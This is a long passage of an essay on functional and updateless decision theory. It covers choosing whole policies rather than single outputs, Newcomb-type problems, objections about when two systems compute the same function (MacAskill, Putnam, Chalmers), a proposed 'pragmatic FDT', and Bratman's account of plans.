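Suppose copy 1 chooses output by output. To compare A with B, she has to decide what the procedure would output on input "2" if she chose each one. If she thinks the two outputs always match, either choice earns nothing. If she thinks they always differ, either choice earns $20 in total. A and B tie in both cases. Copy 2 faces the same tie, and if they both break ties alphabetically, they both choose A and get nothing. Copy 1 could instead hold the output on "2" fixed and choose the opposite, but then she needs to know what that output is, and copy 2 is trying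 to work out the same thing about her.

In the comments on *UDT1.01*, the first of ten posts on turning updateless decision theory into a workable algorithm, Dai later explained that he had expected the best overall mapping to "somehow fall out of" choosing the best output for each input, because the theory already allowed for correlations between copies of the agent. He fixed the problem by having the agent choose the whole mapping, a table that gives an output for each input. Of the four possible tables here, "A on 1, B on 2" and "B on 1, A on 2" each earn $20. The copies still have to break the tie between these two tables, but they do the same calculation with the same tie-breaking rule, so they pick the same table, and each then looks up her own number.

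McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the two versions formally. Both use a "mathematical intuition" *M*, which returns the probability that the world's history will be *E*, given something about the agent. *U*(*E*) is the value of that history, and the sums run over all possible histories.

UDT1: on input *X*, return the output *Y* with the highest Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

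UDT1.1: find the mapping *f* with the highest Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*), then return *f*(*X*)

The second version doesn't use *X* until the last step, so the agent can do the whole calculation before she receives any input, and if she remembers the result, she never has to repeat it. We can change the FDT equation in the same way. The agent sets the outputs for all observations at once to match a policy π, instead of setting one output with do(**FDT(P, G, x)** = *a*). She then finds the π with the highest expected value and takes the action it assigns to *x*.

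Is this change necessary, given that better beliefs would also get the copies their money? Suppose copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Each then makes the best reply, and both turn out to be right. More generally, the copies win the $20 whenever each is certain what would follow from each of her options, and is right both about what actually happens and about what would happen if someone altered her output alone.

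This fix only partly works. The mirror-image beliefs, on which copy 1 chooses B, meet the conditions equally well, and the correlation between the copies favours neither set. The conditions also guarantee only that neither copy could do better by changing just her own answer. Game theorists call such a combination of choices a Nash equilibrium, and as *UDT1.01* points out, players who share a goal can be in an equilibrium that is worse for all of them than some other combination. In Dai's game, every equilibrium in which neither copy randomises happens to be a best outcome.

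Another objection is that choosing a table gives each copy too much power. According to *Functional Side Effects*, a LessWrong post, copy 1 acts as though she had complete control over copy 2's output. This is fair when both copies want the same thing, but their aims could have differed. Suppose copy 1 will die if the letters match and copy 2 will die if they differ. Before she looks at her number, an agent who cares equally about both copies is indifferent among the four tables, because one copy dies whichever she chooses. Once the copies have looked, copy 1 wants the letters to differ and copy 2 wants them to match.

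A defender of tables can reply that an agent whose aims may change after looking has a reason to choose the table beforehand, since its later self may work against its present aims. This is a good reply for copies, who were once a single agent with a single set of aims. It is weaker for two strangers who use the same procedure but want opposite things, because no single agent could ever have chosen for both.

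### Four policies for two transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, has only one agent and one predictor. The agent has four possible policies, because she can take one box or two if she sees that B is full, and one or two if she sees that it is empty. As before, the predictor is 99% accurate, and it fills B only if it expects the agent to take one box on seeing B full.

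| If B is full | If B is empty | Calculation | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | Two boxes | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 | $990,010 |
| One box | One box | 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 | $990,000 |
| Two boxes | Two boxes | 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
| Two boxes | One box | 0.99 × $0 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy here gives different answers to different inputs, so "one-boxer" doesn't adequately describe it. Someone who one-boxes whatever she sees loses $10 on average, because the predictor misjudges her in 1% of cases and she then gives up $1,000 for nothing.

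Fiona reached the same policy earlier by choosing one output at a time. This worked because the best answer to each input doesn't depend on her answer to the other. If the box is full, one-boxing is better by $979,010 if she would two-box on an empty one, and by $979,990 if she wouldn't. If the box is empty, two-boxing is better by $10 or $990, depending on what she would do with a full one. In Dai's game, by contrast, the best answer to "1" depends entirely on the answer to "2".

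A small change to the boxes produces the same difficulty. Suppose the predictor is 99% accurate and fills B if and only if she expects the agent to give the *same* answer to both inputs. Always two-boxing is now worth $991,000 and always one-boxing $990,000, while the mixed policies are worth $10,990 (one-boxing only on a full box) and $10,010 (one-boxing only on an empty box). An agent who expects to one-box on an empty box should one-box on a full one, and vice versa. Changing either answer alone would cost the agent at least $979,010, so an agent who chooses output by output can settle on $990,000 and miss the extra $1,000, which she can find only by comparing whole tables.

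A predictor can set more complicated conditions than these. *UDT1.01* considers a predictor who examines four situations with two possible acts in each. The predictor could attach any payoff to each of the sixteen combinations of acts, so the agent can't in general find the best combination by choosing each act separately.

Some lines of a policy's table may describe situations that the agent could never be in. Suppose the predictor is perfect and the agent would two-box on seeing B full. She will then never see it full, so asking what she would do in that situation means reasoning from a contradiction, from which anything follows. *A Short Note on UDT*, another LessWrong post, observes that the theory avoids this problem by mapping inputs, rather than situations, to outputs. We can give her procedure the input "B is full" and record its output, even though no real full box could give her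 that input. A perfect predictor can do the same before deciding whether to fill the box. The line for "full" then determines the agent's payoff, although she never sees a full box.

### Answers that pay off elsewhere

Counterfactual mugging is a case of this kind that doesn't involve an impossible situation. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $100, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $10 = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. When the coin lands heads, an agent with the policy of paying gets $100 because of how she would have answered a request that she never receives.

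The original FDT equation also leads Fiona to pay. When the coin lands tails, she varies her output for "tails" but doesn't use the observation to rule out heads, so her model still gives each side a probability of one half. A timeless agent updates on the observation first, so she rules out heads and keeps her $10. Paying therefore requires an agent to judge her options by the beliefs she held before the coin landed, but it doesn't require her to choose all her answers together. Dai's game does require her to choose them together, so an agent could pay the mugger and still fail to coordinate with her copy. Whether it is rational to pay after learning that the coin landed tails is a separate dispute, about whether one should judge an act by the plan it belongs to.

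An answer can also affect how often its own input arrives. *UDT1.01* gives the example of a house with a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $10,000 to remove. A reliable predictor sends the owner a letter if either the house has termites or the owner will respond to the letter by paying $100, but not both.

- An owner who would pay gets the letter in the 99% of cases without termites. She loses $99 on average in payments and $100 on average to termites, or $199 in total.
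- An owner who would refuse gets the letter only if she has termites. She loses $100 on average.

A policy of paying when the letter arrives doesn't change the chance that the house has termites, and only brings more letters. An owner reading the letter might still wish to be someone who pays, because those who pay after getting it have no termites.

### FDT as a search over programs

We can restate the policy version of FDT without graphs or special operators by treating the environment as a program that takes a policy as its argument and returns a payoff. The agent tries each policy in turn and picks the one with the highest return:

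best policy = the *policy* with the highest environment(*policy*)

For the transparent boxes, the environment could be this program:

```
environment(policy):
    prediction = policy("full")
    with probability 0.01, reverse the prediction
    if prediction is "one-box":
        seen = "full",  B = 1,000,000
    otherwise:
        seen = "empty", B = 0
    choice = policy(seen)
    if choice is "one-box", return B
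    otherwise, return B + 1,000
```

On average, the program returns the four payoffs in the table above. It calls the policy twice, once for the prediction and once for the choice. No signal passes between the calls, but if "seen" is "full", both calls return the same answer because they apply the same policy to the same input. A program for the twin prisoner's dilemma also calls the policy twice, once for each prisoner. So the correlation that looked mysterious in Newcomb's problem is ordinary, since programs often call the same function in two places.

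On this restatement, CDT and FDT disagree less about how to maximise than about which program the agent is in. In the causal decision theorist's version, an extra line after the second call replaces the choice with an act the predictor knew nothing about. A cosmic ray that struck the agent's brain or hardware at the last moment would have this effect. If the world contains such a line, two-boxing is correct, because the agent can change her act without changing the prediction.

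That is clearer, but it doesn't settle the disagreement, because someone has to write the program first. The line `prediction = policy("full")` assumes that the prediction comes from the agent's policy. If the predictor relies on a gene, the line should compute the prediction from the gene instead, and the search will favour two-boxing. An agent who doesn't know how the predictor works doesn't know which line to write, and running the search won't help her find out. The graph in the original equation also had to come from outside. *UDT1.01* makes a similar complaint about updateless decision theory, which relies on a huge amount of information about the environment that someone has put into the problem description without explaining where it came from.

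The search needs the same impossible supposition as FDT′, even though every policy on the list is one that some program could follow. A predictor who models the agent is modelling the search itself, but the environment program calls whichever policy the agent is trying out. If the first line called the search instead, the search would run the environment, which would run the search again, and the calculation would never end. The restatement therefore keeps the counterpossible but builds it into the way the environment uses its argument, where it is easier to overlook.

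Searching every table also takes a great deal of computation. An agent who acts at ten successive steps, with two possible acts each time and two possible observations between one step and the next, could be at any of 1,023 points, depending on what she has observed so far. A policy must name an act for each point, so there are 2^1023 policies, a number with 308 digits. *UDT1.01* argues that no general shortcut exists, because for any policy one can invent an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others. A real agent would therefore have to know in advance that her environment has some simpler structure, or choose output by output and risk the failures described above.

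### How different two inputs have to be

Dai's copies succeed because they have different numbers. Without the numbers, both would receive the same input, so every table would give them the same answer and they would get nothing. If each tossed a coin instead, they would have a 50% chance of choosing differently and would get $10 in total on average. The tosses have to be independent, so that they are in effect another input that can differ between the copies. If the copies used identical random-number generators in identical states, they would choose alike again.

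*Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* discusses players who expect others like themselves to choose as they do. It says that such players can choose different options if they can see player numbers, but that choosing differently is hard if they and their surroundings are physically the same as far as they can tell. A scratch on the wall of one player's room could serve instead of the numbers, but the players would also need to know that only one room has a scratch and settle on the same way of using it.

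Drawing very fine distinctions between inputs causes the opposite problem. Suppose the predictor in the standard Newcomb's problem imagined the agent at a clean table, but the real table has a coffee stain. If "clean" and "stained" are different inputs, the agent can one-box on "clean" and two-box on "stained". If she knows which input the predictor used, this plan has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000, which is $1,000 more than one-boxing on both. No predictor foresees every such detail, so FDT might seem to recommend two-boxing in any realistic case.

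An agent rarely knows which details the predictor left out. If she changes her answer to some input from one box to two, she gains $1,000 whenever she receives that input, and loses $980,000 on average whenever the predictor used it. The change increases her expected winnings only if she is more than 980 times as likely to receive the input as the predictor is to have used it. A stain that she is sure the predictor missed meets this condition, but most details don't. So she can usually ignore small differences between inputs, but this follows from her beliefs about the predictor, not from the definition of a policy.

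It is also unclear where the input stops and the agent begins. On one view, the input is only what she hasn't yet taken in, and everything she already knows is part of the program. The difference matters in the *Weird Random Newcomb Problem*, in which a predictor draws a program at random from an enormous set. Every policy has an opposite that the predictor is just as likely to draw, so the agent's choice of policy, judged from the start, makes no difference on average. But if she takes it as given that the predictor drew exactly her program, she will want the act that pays best in that case, even though winning there means giving something up where the predictor drew her opposite. FDT's advice therefore depends on whether "the predictor drew me" is an observation that selects a line of the table or part of the model she uses to evaluate the table.

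Outputs raise a similar question. In a variant of Dai's example, the copies get no numbers, and each faces a panel with two buttons. They are paid only if one presses the left button and the other presses the right. If both panels have A on the left and B on the right, identical reasoning makes the copies press the same button, and they earn nothing. If the labels on one panel are swapped, they still choose the same letter, but it is now on opposite sides, so they are paid. Relabelling the options therefore matters to agents who rely on giving the same answer, although game theorists normally assume that it makes no difference, as *Identifiability Problem* notes. These agents first need a way to tell which of one agent's inputs and outputs count as the same as the other's.

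## When do two systems run the same program?

The puzzle of the swapped button labels also arises wherever FDT treats something outside the agent as an instance of her decision function. Fiona can suppose that the predictor's model changes its answer along with her only if the model computes the same function as her brain. Her brain is made of cells, and the model might be made of circuits or be a page of notes, so something has to make it true that they compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that there are facts about whether two systems compute the same function, but several critics think there are none.

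### Function, program and the inputs that matter

Imagine four machines that receive lists of three digits, of which there are 1,000.

- The first uses insertion sort, placing one digit at a time among those it has already placed. Given 3, 1, 2, it starts with 3, puts 1 before it, and then puts 2 between them.
- The second uses mergesort. It splits the list into 3 and 1, 2, then rebuilds it by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front digits.
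- The third does no sorting. It has a table with 1,000 lines, finds the line for 3, 1, 2 and prints the answer next to it.
- The fourth prints 1, 2, 3 whatever it receives.

The first three machines compute the same function, because they give the same output for every list, but they go through different steps and so run different programs. The fourth computes another function and gets only six lists right, the six orderings of 1, 2 and 3. But if we are about to give all four machines one of those six lists, the fourth gives the same output as the others for any list they might get.

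FDT defines subjunctive dependence in terms of functions, so it allows a predictor to reach Fiona's answer by steps she would never take. That seems right, since a predictor who reasons by shortcuts can still track her choice, and requiring the same program would exclude such a predictor. But requiring agreement only on the inputs that matter now is far too weak. The standard Newcomb's problem gives Fiona one input and two possible answers, so a tossed coin agrees with her half the time, and nobody thinks that how it lands depends on her decision.

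The lookup table shows that computing the same function isn't enough either. Suppose an engineer filled in one table by running mergesort, while someone else filled in another by throwing dice and, by luck, got every line right. Judged by their outputs, both tables compute the sorting function. But if that function had a different value for 3, 1, 2, only the engineer's table would have a different line. The dice table matches by coincidence, like the pink calculators in Paris and Tokyo. Under FDT, then, two systems run the same program only if they agree for the right reason.

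Levinstein and Soares describe a lookup table of this sort in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, an appointment book that Death may consult to find out where the agent will be. They say that if she thinks the book is reliable, she should think that its entry depends on her decision procedure. This is plausible if whoever wrote the book worked from her procedure, but the book's reliability alone doesn't show that anyone did.

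The agreement is hard to explain by the programs' steps, because computer scientists have found it hard to say when two programs take the same ones. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) places algorithms between programs and functions. It defines an algorithm as a class of programs that are "essentially the same", and acknowledges that this judgment is partly subjective. In *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, the possible definitions range from treating every program as a different algorithm to treating all programs that compute the same function as one algorithm. According to *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), no precise definition can capture the ordinary idea, because people can reasonably disagree about particular pairs of programs. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) instead offers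 a family of definitions, each of which captures the idea to some degree.

Sameness of function is precisely defined, but *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* notes that it is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine, for every pair of programs, whether they compute the same function. We can test the sorting machines on all 1,000 lists, but a person's decision function has far too many inputs for that, so Fiona might never learn whether a predictor's model computes hers.

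### MacAskill's two calculators

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2019) questions whether there is a fact of the matter about whether two systems run the same program. He compares an ordinary calculator with one from a foreign land that is identical, except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours would not. If we enter 2 + 2, ours displays 4 and the foreign one displays −4.

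MacAskill compares our calculator with one from a foreign land that shows a minus sign where ours shows none and omits it where ours shows one. If people there read the minus sign as we do, their calculator works out the sum and outputs its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If they write the sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are really only two physical processes, and that there is no further fact about which algorithm either machine is running until someone interprets the inputs and outputs.

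He then applies this to Newcomb's problem. Even if the predictor simulates Fiona in full detail, whether the simulation runs her algorithm depends on how we interpret its symbols, a choice he considers arbitrary. FDT recommends taking one box under one interpretation and two under another. He believes the same problem would arise for a theory that required the algorithms only to be similar, or that let the output of one algorithm depend on the output of a different one.

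MacAskill says FDT's defenders could best respond with an account of physical computation that picks out the interpretations they want. But on most such accounts, a system runs an algorithm if we can map its physical states onto the algorithm's states. Many mappings usually work, so one system runs a great many algorithms at once. Suppose some process in the US economy happens to have the same structure as Fiona's decision process. When she supposes a different output for her function, she must suppose a different economy too. Her choice between one box and two would then depend partly on how well the economy would do in each case.

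MacAskill makes two separate objections: that there are too few facts about what a system computes, and that there are too many. The first is weaker than it seems. Suppose the predictor's model prints "two" whenever Fiona would take one box and "one" whenever she would take two. The predictor knows this, so she fills box B when she reads "two". Whether we say that the model runs Fiona's algorithm in a different notation or that it runs the opposite algorithm, box B is full if Fiona's function outputs one-boxing and empty if it outputs two-boxing, so she has the same reason to take one box. A commenter on MacAskill's essay made a similar point. The commenter called the calculators "clearly isomorphic", meaning that they have the same structure once we translate between their symbols. If Fiona outputs "one-box" and her simulation outputs "une boîte", she can still consider the two outputs together.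 The commenter added that this translation isn't arbitrary, because it is the one relevant to the payoffs. Fiona and the simulation also differ in weight, but that difference would matter only if the problem depended on weight.

If we describe the model as running the opposite algorithm, Fiona has to follow a dependence between two different functions, but the official definition covers only systems that compute the same function. A defender could answer that the foreign calculator first computes the ordinary sum and then reverses its sign, so both machines depend on addition. But we could equally say that our calculator computes the negative of the sum and then reverses the sign. To choose between these descriptions, we would have to open the machines and check whether one has an extra part that flips the sign. That would be a fact about the steps they take, which we were supposed to be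 able to ignore if they computed the same function.

### Rocks, walls and calculators

The objection that there are too many facts comes from the philosophy of mind. Many philosophers have held that having a mind means running the right kind of computation, which would tell us little if everything ran every computation. Hilary Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that nearly everything does. Shagrir, a philosopher of computation, reports that Putnam offered a proof that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

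The proof relies on choosing which physical states count as each state of the automaton. Suppose an automaton goes through the states A, B, A, B in four minutes. A rock is always changing slightly, so over the same four minutes it is in a different exact physical state each minute, labelled r1 to r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock also goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next. We could do the same for any other sequence. John Searle drew a similar conclusion in 1990, when he suggested that the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules must match the program's structure.

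Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replied that Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did. A system implements an automaton only if it would also have gone to the right next state from any other state and on any other input, and nothing about the rock guarantees that. Chalmers found this requirement still too weak, because a rock with a clock and a dial attached could meet it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore considered automata whose states have many parts, and required each part to correspond to a separate part of the physical system. Few objects will meet that condition for any given complicated automaton.

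Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answered Chalmers with a weaker claim than Putnam's. He argued that, over a limited period, every open system implements the *trace* of an automaton running a given program on a given input, meaning the series of states the automaton actually passes through. Bishop was asking whether computation could be enough for a mind. FDT's defenders can accept his claim about traces, because a trace is no use to Fiona. If we match a rock's states to her deliberation after the fact, we learn nothing about what the rock would have done if she had faced a different problem. She needs a predictor whose model would have matched her deliberation on that problem too, so FDT's defenders have their own reason to insist on the conditionals that Chalmers requires.

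Those conditionals can support the claim that the predictor's model computes Fiona's function. But they describe what a system would do with other *inputs*, whereas Fiona supposes a different *output* for the input she has. She still needs the counterpossible to conclude that the model would have output "two-box" if her function had.

Chalmers's conditions also don't settle the case of MacAskill's calculators, since on either reading both machines would display the proper figures for any sum entered. A simpler example is an electronic circuit whose output voltage is high only when both of its input voltages are high. If high voltage stands for "true", the circuit computes "and". If low voltage stands for "true", it computes "or". Shagrir argues more generally that the available theories of implementation, including Chalmers's, allow one system to implement several complex automata at once.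 For someone who thinks that minds are computations, this raises the possibility of one brain with several minds. For FDT, multiple descriptions are often not a problem, because the circuit's "and" and "or" describe the same pattern of voltages, and a change under one description is also a change under the other.

The US economy is a harder case. On Chalmers's conditions, some part of it would have to respond as Fiona would to every situation she might face, with separate parts for the separate parts of her deliberation. That is very unlikely, but one could insist that if it did happen, the economy would contain another twin of hers, which she should take into account. Abram Demski, who defends FDT in comments on MacAskill's essay, instead agrees that a successful account shouldn't link her choice to the economy, and he calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding such an account.

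Demski replies to the rest of the objection by arguing that other people also need facts about what a system computes. Anyone who thinks that suffering depends on what a brain computes, for example, must assume that the physical facts settle what it computes. This argument will persuade only people who already hold a computational view of the mind, the view Putnam set out to undermine. Demski also points out that the probabilities in a decision problem are already partly a matter of judgment, though he grants that more indeterminacy is worse.

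### Twins who are only similar

Most twins and predictors don't compute exactly the agent's function. Levinstein and Soares describe the agent's psychological twin as running "a close approximation" of her algorithm. They say that if a predictor runs a decent but imperfect approximation of the agent, its output and hers should still vary together in the scenarios she imagines. They concede that this requires a notion of similarity between algorithms, and that nobody has a full theory of it. They also concede that FDT needs a more developed theory to succeed, but they think the right verdicts are clear in the cases they discuss.

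Two predictors can each be right 99% of the time in different ways. One has an exact model of Fiona and misreports its output once in a hundred cases. Fiona's graph can represent this predictor with a chance variable for the error. The other has a simplified model that leaves out a consideration, so it gives Fiona's answer in only 99 problems out of 100. This model computes a different function from Fiona's, and the definition of subjunctive dependence doesn't specify what happens to its output when she varies hers. Agreement between the two functions on the one input that matters doesn't fill this gap. If the model outputs "one-box", they agree on that input only as long as Fiona also outputs "one-box", so they may disagree when she supposes that she outputs "two-box".

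Recent work in computer science doesn't fill this gap. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), which shares its title with the 2008 paper, replaces the yes-or-no question with a distance between programs, measured by chains of transformations that turn one program into another without changing the function it computes. This distance is defined for insertion sort and mergesort, but not for Fiona and a rough model of her, because they compute different functions.

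The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes this gap his main objection in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. The essay repeats MacAskill's calculator example but begins with a predictor whose algorithm is not quite the same as the agent's. Suppose the agent's function had the output "two-box", which is mathematically impossible. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle whether the predictor's different function would also have had a different output. He concludes that FDT gives no advice even in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor runs an exact simulation.

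He also argues that correlation can't measure how similar two algorithms are. If we used the probability of the predictor's output *given* the agent's, the repaired theory would recommend one-boxing even when the predictor reads a gene, just as EDT does. Counting only correlations between algorithms would exclude the gene, but it wouldn't exclude an algorithm that checks people for a lesion and, if it finds one, harms their health and makes them more likely to smoke. Its output correlates with smoking, so the repaired theory would advise against smoking, although abstaining wouldn't protect anyone. The measure of similarity therefore can't depend on how well outputs correlate, or on irrelevant resemblances such as making the same jokes, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that anything is left for it to depend on.

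The remaining candidate is the reasoning steps that the two systems share. A simplified model of Fiona copies most of her steps, whereas the algorithm that checks for lesions copies none. If a shared step had gone differently, both outputs would have changed, but a change in the step that the model leaves out would have affected only Fiona's. When Fiona supposes a different output, she doesn't specify which step changed, so she needs a probability that it was a shared one. In Newcomb's problem a rough guess is enough, because the payoffs favour one-boxing even if that probability is very small. A critic can still ask what the probability is about if no fact determines which step would have changed.

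Bentham's Bulldog adds a paradox in which an agent faces her twin in a prisoner's dilemma. The twin has been psychologically identical to her up to that moment, and defects. FDT then seems to imply that she should defect too, since cooperating would gain her nothing. But if she defects, the two have run the same algorithm, so she should have cooperated. And if she cooperates, they have run different algorithms, so she should have defected. He stipulates that she doesn't base her choice on her twin's, and asks which act she has most reason to perform given all the facts.

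The paradox assumes that whether two people run the same algorithm depends on what they do on this occasion. This is true if we compare functions by their outputs, because the agent's output in this dilemma is one of the outputs compared. But the steps each person is set to follow are in place before either chooses, so the assumption doesn't follow if we compare those steps instead. Two people with the same steps and the same input will choose alike unless one slips or chooses partly at random, and a slip by the twin doesn't give the agent a different program. FDT's defenders therefore have a reason to care about programs, even though their definition mentions only functions.

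Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, thinks that most people don't know which function they compute, because they have no introspective access to how they decide. Such a person can avoid the counterpossible by taking "my decision function" to mean whichever function she uses. But then there must be a fact about which function she uses in every scenario she considers, so this doesn't answer MacAskill's objection. Kocurek also defines the function as one that assigns a value to each option, and he sets aside finer distinctions between algorithms. On that definition, two people who always make the same choices can still compute different functions, for example if one assigns a higher value to every option.

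### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026 a defender of the theory proposed a version, "pragmatic FDT", that stops looking for a definition of sameness. An agent who follows it looks for a *relabelling*, a two-way translation that pairs her inputs and outputs with those of some other process. If *f* is her function, *g* is the other process and φ is the relabelling, φ fits when

*g*(φ(*x*)) = φ(*f*(*x*))

for every input *x* that it covers. If we relabel her input and run the other process, we get the relabelled version of her output. For MacAskill's calculators, φ leaves the sums alone and reverses the sign of the answers. We don't have to decide whether the machines run the same algorithm, because the translation works whatever the foreign users mean by the sign. A relabelling also doesn't have to cover everything. Two negotiators might match only in how they respond to a very low offer.

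The agent then decides in four steps:

1. **Baseline.** She works out which act CDT recommends and what that act is worth.
2. **Search.** She looks for relabellings between her own decision process and parts of the world that are likely to be true.
3. **Evaluate.** For each relabelling, she finds the input-output map that would be best if her choosing it also fixed the matching map in the other process. She weights this by the probability that the relabelling is true, and assumes that otherwise the world ignores her choice, as in the baseline.
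4. **Adopt or default.** If the best map for some relabelling beats the baseline, that relabelling is "exploitable". She adopts the best map that she has found in this way, and follows CDT if she has found none.

Suppose Fiona expects to take both boxes by default, so she thinks B has a 1% chance of being full. The baseline is worth $11,000. She then learns of a simulation that may match her decision process, and gives this relabelling a probability of *p*. One-boxing is worth $990,000 if the relabelling is true and $10,000 if it is false. The weighted average is higher than the baseline whenever *p* is more than 1 in 980, the same threshold she gets by averaging over graphs in ordinary FDT.

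This result depends on what she believes in the first step. If she foresees that she will take one box, she is 99% sure that B is full. CDT holds this probability fixed, so the baseline is worth $991,000, while one-boxing is worth $990,000 whatever *p* is. No relabelling is exploitable, so she takes both boxes, and once she foresees that, she is back where she started. To avoid this loop, the first step should use the beliefs she would have if she expected to follow the baseline. The four steps don't include this rule, but it would be easy to add.

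For the second step, the agent uses ordinary reasoning about when two processes compute the same thing. An exact copy is the easiest case. Two machines running identical code also match, unless a hardware fault or a difference in timing makes their results differ. If two programs differ but do the same job, or if she can't see how a system works, she tries many inputs and looks for one on which the two disagree. When someone claims they can predict her, she checks their record and may use randomised trials to rule out a mere correlation, such as one due to a gene.

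### Can discovery replace sameness?

Pragmatic FDT handles the case of the economy well. We could match some of last year's price movements to Fiona's decisions, but only by pairing them off after seeing both lists, as Putnam did with the rock. She could not use that mapping to predict next year's prices. It would fail if she tested it on new inputs, so she would have no reason to believe it. Tests on new inputs serve the same purpose as Chalmers's conditionals, and an agent can carry out many of them.

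But over a single input, any two processes match under some relabelling, because we can pair whatever one does with whatever the other does. We could pair Fiona's "one-box" with the absence of a gene, so relabelling alone does not exclude the gene. The third step excludes it by assuming that when a relabelling is true, choosing a map also fixes the matching process. If "true" means only that the two processes reliably match, a gene that reliably matches Fiona's choices qualifies, and the theory reduces to EDT. If it means that the other process *would have been different* had she chosen differently, the theory relies on the subjunctive dependence it was meant to avoid.

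A defender can answer that experiments give the second meaning enough content. We can change how people decide, by teaching or paying them, and see whether a predictor's later forecasts follow. They will if she simulates people but not if she reads their genes. This is a good test where someone can run it, but it tests cause and effect, since the change comes before the forecast. Fiona can't run it on a stranger at the far side of the universe. She would instead have to prove that the stranger's reasoning leads to the same answer as hers, and then suppose that the answer had been different, which is again a counterpossible.

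The advice also depends more on what the agent can discover. Ordinary FDT already relies on her own graph, so an agent with a poor graph may take both boxes when an arrow really runs from her function to the prediction, but her mistake there is about the world. In pragmatic FDT, the limits of her search are part of the procedure. Its proponent accepts that agents with different abilities to find relabellings will "legitimately decide differently", and that a true and useful relabelling may be beyond an agent's reach. Pragmatic FDT therefore still requires facts about which relabellings are true, which MacAskill denied exist, and it gives no account of what makes them true. It is useful because an agent can use it to decide how to act while that question remains open, but it doesn't resolve MacAskill's philosophical objection.

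The search also makes it harder to say what the agent's plan is. Suppose Fiona and her twin deliberate alike except that Fiona is better at finding relabellings. She finds the one that links their choices and cooperates. Her twin misses it, follows CDT and defects, leaving Fiona with nothing. Her relabelling covered how the two weigh their options but left out how they search for relabellings, and the difference in their searches led her twin to defect. To rely on a twin, she needs a relabelling that covers the search as well as the choice. Her plan then has to include the procedure she uses to look for other instances of that plan.

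## Does an automatic if-then response count as part of the plan?

A woman blinks if something flies towards her eye. If she is the last to leave the house, she locks the front door, usually without noticing. She has also resolved to refuse if her brother asks for money again. All three are conditional dispositions. A complete table of what her body does would list each of them, and someone who knew the table could exploit any of them.

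These responses differ in what it would take to change them. Suppose someone offers her $1,000 to do the opposite. She will leave the door unlocked if she remembers the offer in time, and she will at least think again about her brother, but she will still blink, because deliberation has little effect on blinking. Under FDT, she should choose the best output of the function her decision process computes, so we need to know whether the blink is one of that function's outputs.

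### Plans that people adopt

In ordinary speech, a plan is something a person has made. The philosopher Michael Bratman describes people as planning agents in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (2017). They use plans to settle practical questions in advance and to guide what they do. Once they have a plan, they need to work out the means, and the plan rules out some of the options. Plans are usually partial, and people fill them in over time. In an example from *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* (van Hees and Roy 2007), someone intends to go to Paris, then to go by train, and then to leave at 9.15.

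Van Hees and Roy also summarise what Bratman's theory requires of a rational planner. Her intentions must be consistent, so she can't plan to hear Bob Dylan in Paris and see a film in Amsterdam on the same evening. They must be feasible as far as she knows, and she must eventually find the means to carry them out. They must also be stable, which means she doesn't reopen a settled question unless something unforeseen happens. Stability saves her from deliberating again and lets other people rely on her.

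A blink has almost none of these features. The woman never adopted it, and it doesn't lead her to look for means. If she blinks while an optician is putting drops in her eye, she hasn't made inconsistent plans. Her habit of locking the door is closer to a plan, and Bratman gives habits a role in planning itself. *Planning and the Stability of Intention* emphasises that people often stick to an intention without deliberating about whether to, because habits govern when they reconsider. Even a deliberate resolution can therefore rely on an automatic response, as the woman's may if she refuses without weighing the matter when the brother asks again.

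FDT's map from inputs to outputs leaves out most of what Bratman means by a plan. Suppose two people always refuse their brothers. One resolved to do so years ago and has not reconsidered since, while the other thinks it through each time and always reaches the same answer. On Bratman's account, only the first has a plan to refuse, but the two have the same map. The map also doesn't represent a plan's resistance to reconsideration. If the first person would think again on hearing that her brother was ill, the map includes "he is ill" as another input with its own output.

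The map also covers situations that a plan would leave out. Van Hees and Roy distinguish a *strategy*, which names an act for every point at which the agent might have to choose, from a *plan of action*, which leaves out any point that following the plan would keep her from reaching. The policies that FDT compares are strategies in this sense. In one example, an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 40 and a coin toss. Heads pays 100, and on tails she chooses again, between 0 and 100. She has four strategies but only three plans of action, because if she takes the sure 40 she needn't plan for tails. Van Hees and Roy remark that when an ideal agent makes decisions on her own, it usually doesn't matter what she would do if she departed from her plan. It can matter a great deal in Newcomb-type cases. For example, someone who would take both transparent boxes never sees box B full because of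 that disposition.

### The wide and the narrow reading

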